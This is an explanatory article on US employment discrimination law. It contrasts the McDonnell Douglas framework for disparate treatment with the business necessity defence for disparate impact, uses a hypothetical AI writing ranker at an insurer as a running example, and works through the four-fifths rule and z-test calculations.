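# How employers justify hiring tools that disadvantage a protected group: McDonnell Douglas and business necessity

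## Disparate treatment, disparate impact and their two defences

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work in the United States. It bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, in hiring as well as in pay, promotion and dismissal. An employer comes under it by having fifteen or more employees for at least twenty weeks of a year, according to the definitions in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. (The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is the federal agency that enforces the act.)

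A rejected applicant can sue under Title VII for disparate treatment, disparate impact, or both. Disparate treatment means that the employer intended to discriminate. Disparate impact means that the employer used a practice that fell more heavily on one group, regardless of intent. Each claim has its own defence, and the defences differ in what the employer must show and how far it must convince the court. A company that ranks applicants by software may therefore have a complete defence to one claim and none to the other.

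### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. If a warehouse manager throws away women's applications unread because he thinks women are too weak for the work, he acts unlawfully because he is rejecting them for their sex. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the principal provision of the 1964 act covered only this kind of discrimination when it was passed, and its wording is the same today. It prohibits an employer from refusing to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".

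Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It is unlawful, regardless of intent, if the employer cannot justify the practice. Suppose a warehouse hires only applicants, men or women, who can lift 100 pounds. Parsons Behle's law firm note *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives a similar rule as an example of a practice that may exclude far more women than men and is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The Supreme Court first read this theory into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

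A rule with neutral wording can still be disparate treatment. If a manager requires applicants to lift 100 pounds because he expects few women to manage it, he is discriminating on purpose. Congress applied the same distinction to drug use. Under § 2000e-2(k)(3), a rule against hiring people who currently and knowingly use illegal drugs is unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate, so an applicant can challenge it as disparate treatment but not for its disparate impact.

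The choice of theory can decide whether a claim is dismissed. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, alleging, among other things, that its AI disadvantaged older applicants. As Manasturean recounts in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate impact claim proceed. The age claim rests on the federal age discrimination act rather than Title VII, but that act separates the two theories in the same way.

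### Production and persuasion

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties, and the two defences differ largely in which duty the employer bears.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, without having to convince the court. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court that the point is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence.

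The difference between a burden of production and a burden of persuasion matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a hiring manager testifies that he rejected an applicant because her cover letter was full of mistakes, and the judge finds this as likely to be true as false. If the employer had only a burden of production, it has met that burden by offering evidence that a court could believe. If it had the burden of persuasion, it loses on that point because it has not shown that the explanation is more likely than not to be true.

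A burden of production is light, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that an employer must meet it with a clear explanation and admissible evidence. A lawyer's argument or a statement in the employer's written answer to the complaint is not enough. The employer does not have to persuade the court that its stated reason actually motivated the decision.

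### The two sequences

When an applicant claims disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, but has no open admission of bias, courts usually apply the three steps from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision. Disparate impact claims have their own steps, which Congress set down in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k) through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Federal Judicial Center's guide (2012) makes the same division, covering *McDonnell Douglas* under individual claims of disparate treatment and the 1991 act under class claims of disparate impact.

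| Step | Disparate treatment (*McDonnell Douglas*) | Disparate impact (§ 2000e-2(k)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The **applicant** makes a prima facie case: she applied, she was qualified, and the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. *Persuasion, though the showing is an easy one.* | The **applicant** shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. *Persuasion.* |
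| 2 | The **employer** states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. *Production only.* | The **employer** shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. *Production and persuasion.* |
| 3 | The **applicant** shows that the employer discriminated on purpose, often by showing that its stated reason is a pretext. *Persuasion.* | The **applicant** shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's need and that the employer refuses to adopt it. *Persuasion.* |

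A prima facie case is what a plaintiff must show before the employer has to answer. A pretext is a reason the employer gives to hide discrimination.

The employer's burden is heavier in the right-hand column because of how Congress defined "demonstrates". An employer loses if it "fails to demonstrate" that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...", and the act defines "demonstrates" as "meets the burdens of production and persuasion". From here on, "business necessity" refers to the whole of that defence. In the left-hand column, the burden of persuasion stays with the applicant throughout, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Burdine*. So the employer wins a disparate treatment case if the evidence on its reason is evenly balanced at the end of the trial, but loses a disparate impact case at the second step if the evidence on job-relatedness is evenly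 balanced.

Since 1991 an applicant has also been able to prove intent without *McDonnell Douglas*, and so establish a violation, by proving that a protected trait was a motivating factor in the decision, even if the employer had other motives. The three *McDonnell Douglas* steps remain the usual route when the evidence of motive is indirect, and they are still good law. The Supreme Court declined to revisit them in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

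The two defences are not interchangeable. In § 2000e-2(k)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, Congress explicitly barred employers from using business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. A warehouse manager who discards women's applications, for example, cannot defend himself by proving that the men he hired moved more boxes. A separate exception in subsection (e) allows employers to select openly by religion, sex or national origin, but not race, for the few jobs where the trait is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business.

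No equally explicit provision bars an employer from defending against a disparate impact claim with an honest, lawful reason for its practice. None is needed, because such a reason answers only a charge of bad intent, and intent is not part of a disparate impact claim under subsection (k). The employer must still prove job-relatedness and business necessity.

The two prohibitions can conflict. In *Ricci*, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams, and all ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw the results out. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that the city had rejected the results because of race, and that trying to avoid disparate impact liability could justify this only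 if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise have been liable. A large gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams might well have been job related. An employer whose hiring tool produces a racial disparity therefore cannot assume that discarding the scores is legally safe.

### Why people confuse them

Both sequences in the table have three steps. The applicant takes the first and last, and in the second the employer gives a business reason for what it did. Lawyers also use the term "prima facie case" under both theories, and "legitimate" describes the employer's reason in a treatment case and the employer's needs in an impact case. The summary "the employer has to give a legitimate business reason" therefore fits both theories but doesn't describe either precisely.

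Judges make the mistake too. Joel Hernandez had worked for Hughes Missile Systems, later part of Raytheon, for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine in 1991 and resigned to avoid dismissal. In 1994 he reapplied with a letter from an Alcoholics Anonymous counselor about his recovery, and the company rejected him. The employee who handled his application testified that the company did not rehire people who had left for misconduct, and that she had not known of his addiction. Hernandez sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which also allows both theories, but he raised disparate impact too late, so only his disparate treatment claim remained.

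The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, nevertheless held that the no-rehire policy could not count as a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason because it screened out recovered addicts. It also remarked that the company had not argued business necessity. Both points belong to a disparate impact case. In *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside, with no dissent. It held that a neutral no-rehire policy met the employer's burden at the second step, leaving only the question of whether the company had really acted on the policy or on Hernandez's disability. By mixing up the two theories, the Ninth Circuit had held the employer to a defence it had no reason to prepare, on a claim that was no longer in the case.

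On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, deliberately blended disparate impact with disparate treatment when it declared the EEOC's rules on disparate impact unconstitutional. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) includes a passage in which the office faulted the agency for not treating disparate impact as a device "to smoke out intentional discrimination". On that view an unequal result matters as a clue to motive. *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, from the law firm Constangy, describes a similar use of pretext in the third step, where an employer's refusal of an equally effective alternative would mark its practice as a pretext for discrimination.

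The wording of subsection (k) barely supports this reading. It does not require applicants to prove intent, and Congress would hardly have needed to add an intent requirement for drug rules if the whole subsection were already about intent. The office relies instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on the worry that impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It is unclear whether courts will accept this argument. The opinion does not change Title VII or stop applicants from suing over disparate impact, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

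### An invented insurer

In this fictional example, an insurance company is hiring claims-correspondence staff, who write to customers about their claims. Each of the 1,000 applicants submits a 300-word statement. The company uses a writing-quality ranker, a model that scores each statement from 0 to 100 for quality of writing and ranks the applicants by score. The company interviews the 252 applicants with the highest scores and rejects the rest. The applicants fall into two groups that differ in national origin, with 600 people in group A and 400 in group B.

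The insurer's process is deliberately simple, with one score and one cut-off, to keep the legal steps clear. Real systems are often harder to break into parts. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that disparate impact doctrine developed around paper tests and is harder to apply when the disputed practice is an opaque model from an outside vendor.

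Suppose an applicant from group B misses the cut and sues on both theories. The insurer answers the disparate treatment claim by calling its hiring manager, who testifies that the company interviewed the 252 highest scorers and that this applicant was not among them. This testimony meets the burden of production because it gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. The company does not have to prove that the scores are any good. The applicant must then persuade the court that the company discriminated on purpose, for instance with evidence that managers chose the ranker because they expected it to screen out many group B applicants.

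The same testimony does not help the insurer against the disparate impact claim, because the applicant is challenging the practice of ranking by score itself. If she proves that this practice causes a disparate impact, the insurer has to persuade the court that a high score on a 300-word statement is related to writing letters about insurance claims, and that choosing interviewees this way is consistent with business necessity.

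## How McDonnell Douglas treats an employer's legitimate reason

An employer can defeat a disparate treatment claim with a harsh or even foolish reason for rejecting someone, as long as it is the real reason and does not depend on a protected trait. Courts trace this rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Later decisions settled how clearly the employer must state its reason and what happens if a judge or jury does not believe it.

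### Percy Green's job application

Percy Green, a black mechanic and laboratory technician, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general cut to its workforce. Green, a civil rights activist, protested that the layoff and the company's hiring practices were racially motivated. In one protest, the "stall-in", activists planned to block the five main roads into the plant with their cars during the morning rush. Green stopped his car on one of the roads and refused to move it. Police towed the car and arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In July 1965, during a picket he led, someone chained and padlocked the front door of an office building where some of the company's staff worked. Green's part in this "lock-in" remains unclear.

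Three weeks later the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down, citing the two protests. He sued, claiming among other things that it had rejected him because of his race. The judges of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri, disagreed on who had to prove what, so the Supreme Court set out an order of proof.

Green first had to make a prima facie case, which he could do by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it had rejected him anyway, and that it had then kept looking for people with his qualifications. He met all four conditions. The company still wanted mechanics, and it admitted that his past work had been satisfactory.

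The company then had to "articulate some legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason" for rejecting him, and his part in the stall-in was enough. The Eighth Circuit had given this reason little weight because it was "subjective", but the Supreme Court thought it deserved much more. In a footnote, the justices accepted that it was hard to test whether a man who had blocked the company's road would be an irresponsible employee. They still found the refusal to hire him rational and neutral, without requiring a study to show that protesters make bad employees.

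Green could then try to show that the reason was a pretext. The most useful evidence would have been that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had committed equally serious acts against it. The Court also allowed evidence about how the company had treated Green when he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful protests, and its general record of employing black workers. It warned that this general record might not settle an individual case. The case went back for a retrial, which Green lost.

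Employers now rely on the light burden from *McDonnell Douglas* when they cite a score, but the case did not involve one. The Eighth Circuit had relied on *Griggs*. The Supreme Court answered that *Griggs* concerned standardized tests that excluded many black workers who could have done the job, whereas McDonnell Douglas had rejected Green for something he had done to the company. The Court noted that the case did not raise the question of what an employer may use to test qualifications.

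### Stating a reason

The prima facie case has remained easy to make. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that a state agency had passed her over for a lesbian woman, demoted her and given her job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown extra "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that requirement. If the invented insurer raised group B's scores to even out its results, a rejected applicant from group A could sue under the same standard as any other plaintiff.

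A prima facie case proves little by itself. The Supreme Court explained in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) that such a case raises an inference of discrimination because an employer who rejects a qualified applicant without explanation has more likely than not acted out of bias. The inference weakens once the employer gives a reason.

Furnco relined blast furnaces with firebrick. Its superintendent hired bricklayers whom he knew or whom others had recommended, and he took no applications at the gate of the site. Three black bricklayers who had applied at the gate sued. An appeals court held that Furnco should have used a method that let it consider more minority applicants, and the Supreme Court reversed. An employer facing a treatment claim does not have to choose the hiring method that opens the most doors, the justices held, and judges should not redesign a company's practices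 unless Congress has told them to. (The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact relies on *Furnco*, although the Supreme Court decided it as a treatment case.)

In *Furnco*, the Court wrote of the employer "proving" that its reason was lawful, which caused some confusion that *Burdine* resolved in 1981. Joyce Burdine had applied to direct a project at a Texas state agency, which gave the job to a man and then dismissed her and two colleagues. The agency's director testified that the three had not worked well together. The appeals court required the agency to prove its reasons and to prove that the man it hired was better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. It held that an employer has only a burden of production and may choose freely between equally qualified people, so long as it does not use an unlawful criterion. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the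 Court gave employers a similarly light burden in disparate impact cases, but Congress reversed that rule two years later.

*Burdine* also gave the employer a strong incentive to answer, because the applicant wins if the court believes her prima facie case and the employer stays silent. If the employer offers evidence of a lawful reason, the presumption in her favour disappears, and she must prove discrimination on all the evidence. The employer's reason must be "clear and reasonably specific" so that she knows what to rebut.

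### When the court does not believe the reason

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that an employer caught giving a false reason does not automatically lose.

Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house for prisoners, lost his job after a series of alleged rule violations. The trial judge found that the violations were not the real reason. Managers had overlooked equally serious or worse violations by Hicks's colleagues, and his supervisor had deliberately provoked the final quarrel. But the judge thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal rather than racial, and ruled for the employer. The Supreme Court approved this reasoning. A court that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination from the lie, but it does not have to, because the plaintiff still has the burden of persuasion on intent. The four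 dissenters objected that this left an employer who lied in court better off than one who gave no reason.

Some appeals courts read *Hicks* to require further evidence of bias even after a plaintiff had disproved the employer's reason. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age discrimination case. The company said it had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor records of his workers' attendance. He showed that his records were accurate, and a jury found for him. The appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. It held that a prima facie case and good evidence that the employer's reason is false will usually be enough for a jury to find discrimination. An employer can still win if the record plainly shows another lawful motive, or if the evidence of falsity is weak and there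 is strong independent evidence that nobody discriminated.

An employer therefore takes a serious risk when it gives a false reason to hide something merely embarrassing. If a manager rejects an applicant to make room for a friend's son but says her writing was weak, a jury that finds he lied may conclude that he discriminated, even though favoring a friend's son is not necessarily discrimination.

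### Neutral policies that fall harder on one group

Walter Biggins was 62 when the Hazen Paper Company fired him, a few weeks before his pension would have vested after ten years of service. A jury found that the company had discriminated by age, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, relying heavily on evidence that the company had wanted to avoid paying the pension. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It reasoned that although older workers are more likely to be close to a pension, an employer can consider years of service while ignoring age, since a 35-year-old may have worked at a company longer than a 62-year-old.

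Firing someone to stop a pension from vesting violates federal pension law, but the company's motive was still not based on age. So "legitimate" in *McDonnell Douglas* means little more than "not the kind of discrimination this statute forbids".

Under the Court's ruling, an employer is still liable for disparate treatment if it uses pension status as a proxy for age, targeting people close to their pensions because it assumes they are old.

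The Supreme Court applied the same logic to the no-rehire rule in *Raytheon*. Such a rule may exclude more people with a history of addiction than people without one, but a manager who rejects an applicant under it for past misconduct has not acted because of the addiction. A neutral policy can therefore be a complete answer to a disparate-treatment claim even when it disadvantages one group more than others.

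### "The model ranked your writing lower"

Suppose the invented insurer emails a rejected applicant from group B a one-line explanation that the model ranked her writing lower. Title VII does not require the company to give her a reason at that stage. But if she sues and makes a prima facie case, the company must produce evidence of its reason, and the reason must be specific enough for her to dispute.

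Cases about human judgments are the nearest guide. In *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, accepted that an employer may reject someone on a subjective impression if it gives a clear factual basis for that impression. In the court's example, it might not be enough for an interviewer to say only that he did not like an applicant's appearance, but it would be enough if he added that the applicant's hair was uncombed.

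*Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019) is closer still, because it concerned a ranking. Richard Figueroa, a Hispanic officer in the US Foreign Service, sued after the State Department repeatedly failed to promote him. The department answered that its selection boards had ranked other candidates higher under its written criteria. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that this answer did not meet even the burden of production, because the department had not explained how the boards applied those broad criteria to him.

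The applicant could argue that her case is the same, because "writing quality" is also a broad criterion and the email tells her the outcome but not the reasons for it. But the insurer can fairly reply that it applied a fixed rule, which was to interview the 252 highest scorers. If the hiring manager produces her score, the lowest score that earned an interview, and a plain explanation of what the ranker measures, she can dispute whether the score was hers, whether the company followed its own cut-off, and whether it cared about writing at all. Most courts would probably accept that as specific enough. An employer that kept no scores, or whose witnesses could not explain what the ranker measures, would be in a much weaker position.

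A breakdown by criterion also helps, because it gives both sides something more concrete to argue about than a single score from 0 to 100. *Utility worker ranked last for promotion sues over discrimination* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a worker who scored "Does not Meet" on half the criteria for a promotion, ranked last, and lost her suit.

*Burdine* protects an employer that honestly misjudges applicants' qualifications. The tool's quality can still be evidence of whether the employer was honest. If managers kept using the ranker even though they knew it gave high marks to gibberish, a jury could reasonably doubt that they had chosen it to find good writers.

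### What would count as pretext

A hiring model has no motive, so the applicant has to look for a discriminatory motive in the people who chose it, set it up and acted on its scores.

Exceptions to the cut-off are the most obvious place to start. The U.S. Supreme Court said McDonnell Douglas could refuse to rehire people who had committed unlawful acts against it only if it applied that criterion to all races alike. Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard* describes a modern equivalent, in which a company fires someone for holding a second job but has knowingly let many employees outside the protected group hold one. If the insurer's managers had interviewed group A applicants who scored below the cut-off but held group B strictly to it, the score would no longer explain why they rejected her. One exception for an applicant whose statement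 failed to upload would prove very little.

An employer that changes its explanation also risks a finding of pretext. Before the *Raytheon* case reached court, the company told the EEOC that it had rejected Joel Hernandez partly because of his past drug use and the lack of evidence that he had recovered. Its witness later testified that she had known nothing of his addiction. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that a jury could treat this conflict as a sign of pretext. An insurer would face the same problem if it cited an applicant's writing in its email, her lack of experience in its reply to the EEOC, and the ranker's score at trial.

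The model's features raise a harder issue. Suppose the ranker marks down any statement that mentions a school outside the United States. If someone at the insurer or its vendor added that feature to screen out people of a certain national origin, it is the kind of proxy *Hazen Paper* warned about, and the claim is disparate treatment. If the model picked up the pattern from old hiring data and nobody noticed, the applicant has strong evidence of disparate impact but little evidence of intent. The claim is harder to classify if managers discover the feature and leave it in place.

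The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans, nearly all of them men, priority for state jobs. The legislators knew that the law would hurt women, but the Court held that this was not enough, because discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of" its harm to a group and not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, an insurer that keeps the ranker because it saves time has not discriminated on purpose, even if its managers know that group B does worse. The insurer has discriminated on purpose if it keeps the ranker because managers like whom it excludes. Internal messages would often be the deciding evidence of motive. If managers rejected a cheaper and more accurate tool just after someone reported that it would let in more of group B, that would strongly suggest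 they wanted to keep group B out.

### The attack on the framework

Most disputes about the framework now concern summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case before trial. Under Rule 56 of the federal civil rules, a judge may grant it only if there is "no genuine dispute" about any fact that matters. The Supreme Court, however, designed *McDonnell Douglas* to help a judge who had heard all the evidence decide who should win. Judges tried Title VII cases without juries until 1991.

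Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in *Hittle v. City of Stockton* that using the framework at this earlier stage had caused widespread confusion. Stockton, California, had dismissed its fire chief, Ronald Hittle, after an investigator listed his attendance at a religious leadership event on city time among his most serious acts of misconduct. Thomas thought the evidence of religious bias was very probably enough for a trial, but the lower courts had ruled for the city because Hittle had not shown that its reasons were a pretext. The city's lawyers, Renne Public Law Group, dispute this account and point out that Hittle conceded the event was not part of his religious practice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

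Three months later Thomas set out his objections more fully in a concurrence in *Ames*, which Gorsuch also joined. He argued that nothing in the text of Title VII supports the three steps. He also objected that *Burdine* requires a plaintiff to prove pretext by a preponderance of the evidence, whereas under Rule 56 she needs only enough evidence to create a genuine dispute. In his view, the framework also leaves out people who could win under the statute, because under the 1991 motivating-factor provision an employer can break the law even if its stated reason is true. Finally, he doubted the distinction courts draw when they apply the framework to circumstantial evidence of bias but not to direct evidence.

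The majority in *Ames* did not take up this challenge and assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment. But it also said that the framework is an orderly way to evaluate evidence and was never meant to be rigid. This is the best reply to Thomas, because much of the harm he describes comes from judges who treat the steps as the only way to prove a claim, and courts can stop doing that without overruling any precedent.

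The Eleventh Circuit has gone furthest in this direction, with an approach it calls the "convincing mosaic". In *Smith v. Lockheed-Martin* (2011), the company had fired a white supervisor over a racist email. He could not identify a black employee whose situation was similar enough to satisfy the usual test. But he had evidence that the company had been more lenient with black employees who sent racist emails about white people, and that managers had recorded employees' race on a chart they used when deciding on discipline. The court held that this evidence, taken together, could convince a jury of discrimination.

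Tjoflat (2025), writing for the same court in *Ismael v. Roundtree*, reversed a trial judge who had confused this approach with the test for pretext. Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born sheriff's deputy in Georgia, lost his job eight days after he complained of race bias. The sheriff's office gave misuse of a patrol car as the reason, and the trial judge dismissed the suit because Ismael had not disproved it. According to Human Resources Director's *Eleventh Circuit revives deputy’s retaliation case against Richmond County Sheriff*, the appeals court wanted the judge to weigh all the evidence together, including the timing, the treatment of other deputies, inconsistencies and departures from normal procedure. Ismael had sued for retaliation under a different civil rights statute, but FordHarrison's *A Wider Lens on Summary Judgment* describes the ruling as covering discrimination claims too.

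Litigants keep asking the Supreme Court to reconsider McDonnell Douglas. Julio Licinio, a former medical school dean in New York, lost his discrimination and retaliation claims under the framework and petitioned the Court to overrule it. Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group that supported him, pointed to suspicious timing, the absence of earlier performance problems, and a university representative's admission about why he was demoted. Nelson Mullins' *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas* notes that the Court denied his petition on 12 January 2026 without asking the defendants to respond. William Shelton's petition asked whether a plaintiff must disprove the employer's reason at all, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*. Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* reported that the Court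 would consider his petition and a similar one in late September. In October the Court refused another such request, in the career counselor's case that Law360 covered.

Lower courts mostly feel unable to abandon *McDonnell Douglas* on their own. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*, which the Fifth Circuit decided on 3 August 2026, Brandon Holloway asked the judges to do so. Procter & Gamble had fired him after audits found breaches of its purchasing rules and he admitted putting personal expenses on a company credit card. He claimed that the company treated non-white colleagues better. The three judges said that the circuit's own precedents bound them. Judge James Ho wrote the only separate opinion, saying that *McDonnell Douglas* was wrong and that he would welcome a chance to revisit those precedents. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod joined his opinion, so two of the three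 judges disagreed with the test they applied.

Holloway's case was a poor test of whether the framework matters, because he would very likely have lost under Rule 56 alone. He had gathered no evidence about how the company treated his colleagues, and he testified that he had only his own and other people's feelings to go on.

### What would change for employers

If the Supreme Court overruled *McDonnell Douglas*, employers would still have to explain their decisions, because an applicant's lawyer would demand the reason before trial and an employer without one would look guilty. But a plausible reason would end the case less often. Venable's *Piecing Together an Employment Discrimination Claim* (2026) already warns employers that claims will be harder to dispose of before trial in places that use the convincing mosaic approach.

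For the insurer, the score would become one piece of evidence among several. If the applicant accepts that she scored below the cut-off and that the company rejected her for it, then under a strict reading of *McDonnell Douglas* she has failed to show pretext and loses. Under Rule 56 and the motivating-factor provision, she could still reach a jury with messages suggesting that managers set the cut-off partly to keep group B out. If the company then proved that it would have rejected her anyway, Title VII would let the court declare the violation, order the company to stop and award some legal fees, but not order it to hire her or pay her damages.

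Dropping the McDonnell Douglas presumption could also hurt applicants, because some might not have enough evidence to reach a jury without it. Under the present rules, a qualified applicant who is rejected needs very little evidence of bias to make the employer give a reason, and wins if the employer gives none.

Disparate impact claims would carry on as before, because the employer's burden there comes from Congress and not from *McDonnell Douglas*.

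## How an applicant ties a disparity to a hiring tool

Under § 2000e-2(k), an applicant must first prove that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a protected group to do worse. Showing that the employer hires few people from that group is not enough. If she fails to prove this, the employer wins without having to show that the practice is job related.

The rejected applicant in the hypothetical insurer example can tie the disparity to the tool fairly easily, because one score and one cut-off decide who gets an interview. This is far harder when a vendor sells several AI features to thousands of employers and each employer sets them up differently. Derek Mobley now faces this difficulty in his suit against Workday.

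### A particular practice

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this imbalance did not make a prima facie case. The workers had to compare the people in the better-paid jobs with the people qualified for those jobs, and to identify the practice that had kept nonwhite workers out. Two years later, Congress reversed the Court on the employer's burden but still required workers to identify a particular practice.

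The 1991 act makes one exception, which lets a court treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". The sponsors' memorandum, the only legislative history the act lets courts use on this point, gives the example of a minimum height and a minimum weight used together to measure strength.

An applicant probably does not need the exception to challenge a model that turns many features of a text into one score. Courts have long treated a written test as one practice without asking which questions caused the gap. The insurer's applicant could likewise challenge the ranker's score without showing whether spelling or sentence length lowered hers. The exception matters more when an employer combines a score with other information and keeps no record of how much each counted.

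Many employers let a recruiter overrule the software, but that human judgment does not take the decision outside disparate impact law. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part held that an applicant can challenge subjective practices for their disparate impact. Clara Watson, a black bank teller in Texas, had applied for four promotions, and the bank gave each one to a white candidate. It had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that an employer could otherwise avoid *Griggs* by adding an interview to a test and never making the test score decisive.

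An applicant can challenge a hiring score even if a recruiter makes the final decision, but causation is harder to prove because the recruiter may have rejected people for reasons unrelated to the score. Four justices in *Watson* said that plaintiffs must isolate the challenged practice and offer statistics strong enough to show that it caused the exclusion.

### One biased stage in a balanced process

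In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected, five to four, a defence that employers sometimes raise, that their final hiring figures are fair. Winnie Teal and three other black state employees were provisional welfare supervisors who failed a written test they had to pass to keep their posts. Of the 48 black candidates, 54% passed, against almost 80% of the 259 white candidates. From those who passed, Connecticut then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones.

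The majority held that this "bottom line" did not defeat the claims of the four who had failed. Title VII forbids practices that deprive an individual of opportunities because of race, and the test had excluded these four before the state corrected anything. The dissenters thought the majority had confused disparate impact with disparate treatment. They argued that disparate impact is about groups, and black candidates as a group had done better than white ones.

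Under *Teal*, the insurer's applicant has a claim at the interview stage, whatever happens later. Suppose the company hires 15 people from group A and 10 from group B, which is 2.5% of the applicants in each group. The 328 people in group B whom the ranker turned away could still challenge its use.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual first measure of a disparity is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines explain how to measure a selection procedure's adverse impact (their term for disparate impact) and how to show that the procedure is job related. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Under the rule, the agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

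The insurer interviewed 180 of the 600 applicants in group A, or 30%, and 72 of the 400 in group B, or 18%.

impact ratio = group B's rate ÷ group A's rate = 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60

That is well below 0.80. The company would have met the rule if it had given 88 of its 252 interviews to people from group B, 16 more than it did.

The rule is easy to apply, but courts do not have to follow it, and the lead opinion in *Watson* called it no more than a rule of thumb. Its result also depends on comparing success rates. If the insurer compared rejection rates instead, the difference would look much smaller, at 70% for group A and 82% for group B.

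### The two-proportion z-test

Courts also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. The two-proportion z-test compares the difference between two selection rates with the difference that random variation would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of groups A and B, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. The insurer interviewed 252 of 1,000 applicants, so p is 0.252.

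z = (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ √[0.252 × 0.748 × (1/600 + 1/400)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 4.3

The gap is about 4.3 standard deviations. If selection were unrelated to group membership, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 50,000 tries. Statisticians commonly use a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to one in twenty. The Supreme Court referred to "two or three standard deviations" in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, and applied the same idea to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* the same year. The gap is large enough under either standard for the insurer's applicant to show a disparity.

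### What the two measures miss

The two measures can disagree, mostly because the z-test depends heavily on the number of applicants, which the four-fifths rule doesn't take into account. The figures below are invented.

| Selected from each group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer: 180 of 600 and 72 of 400 | 0.60 | 4.3 |
| A small employer: 15 of 50 and 9 of 50 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| A very large employer: 15,000 of 50,000 and 14,500 of 50,000 | 0.97 | 3.5 |

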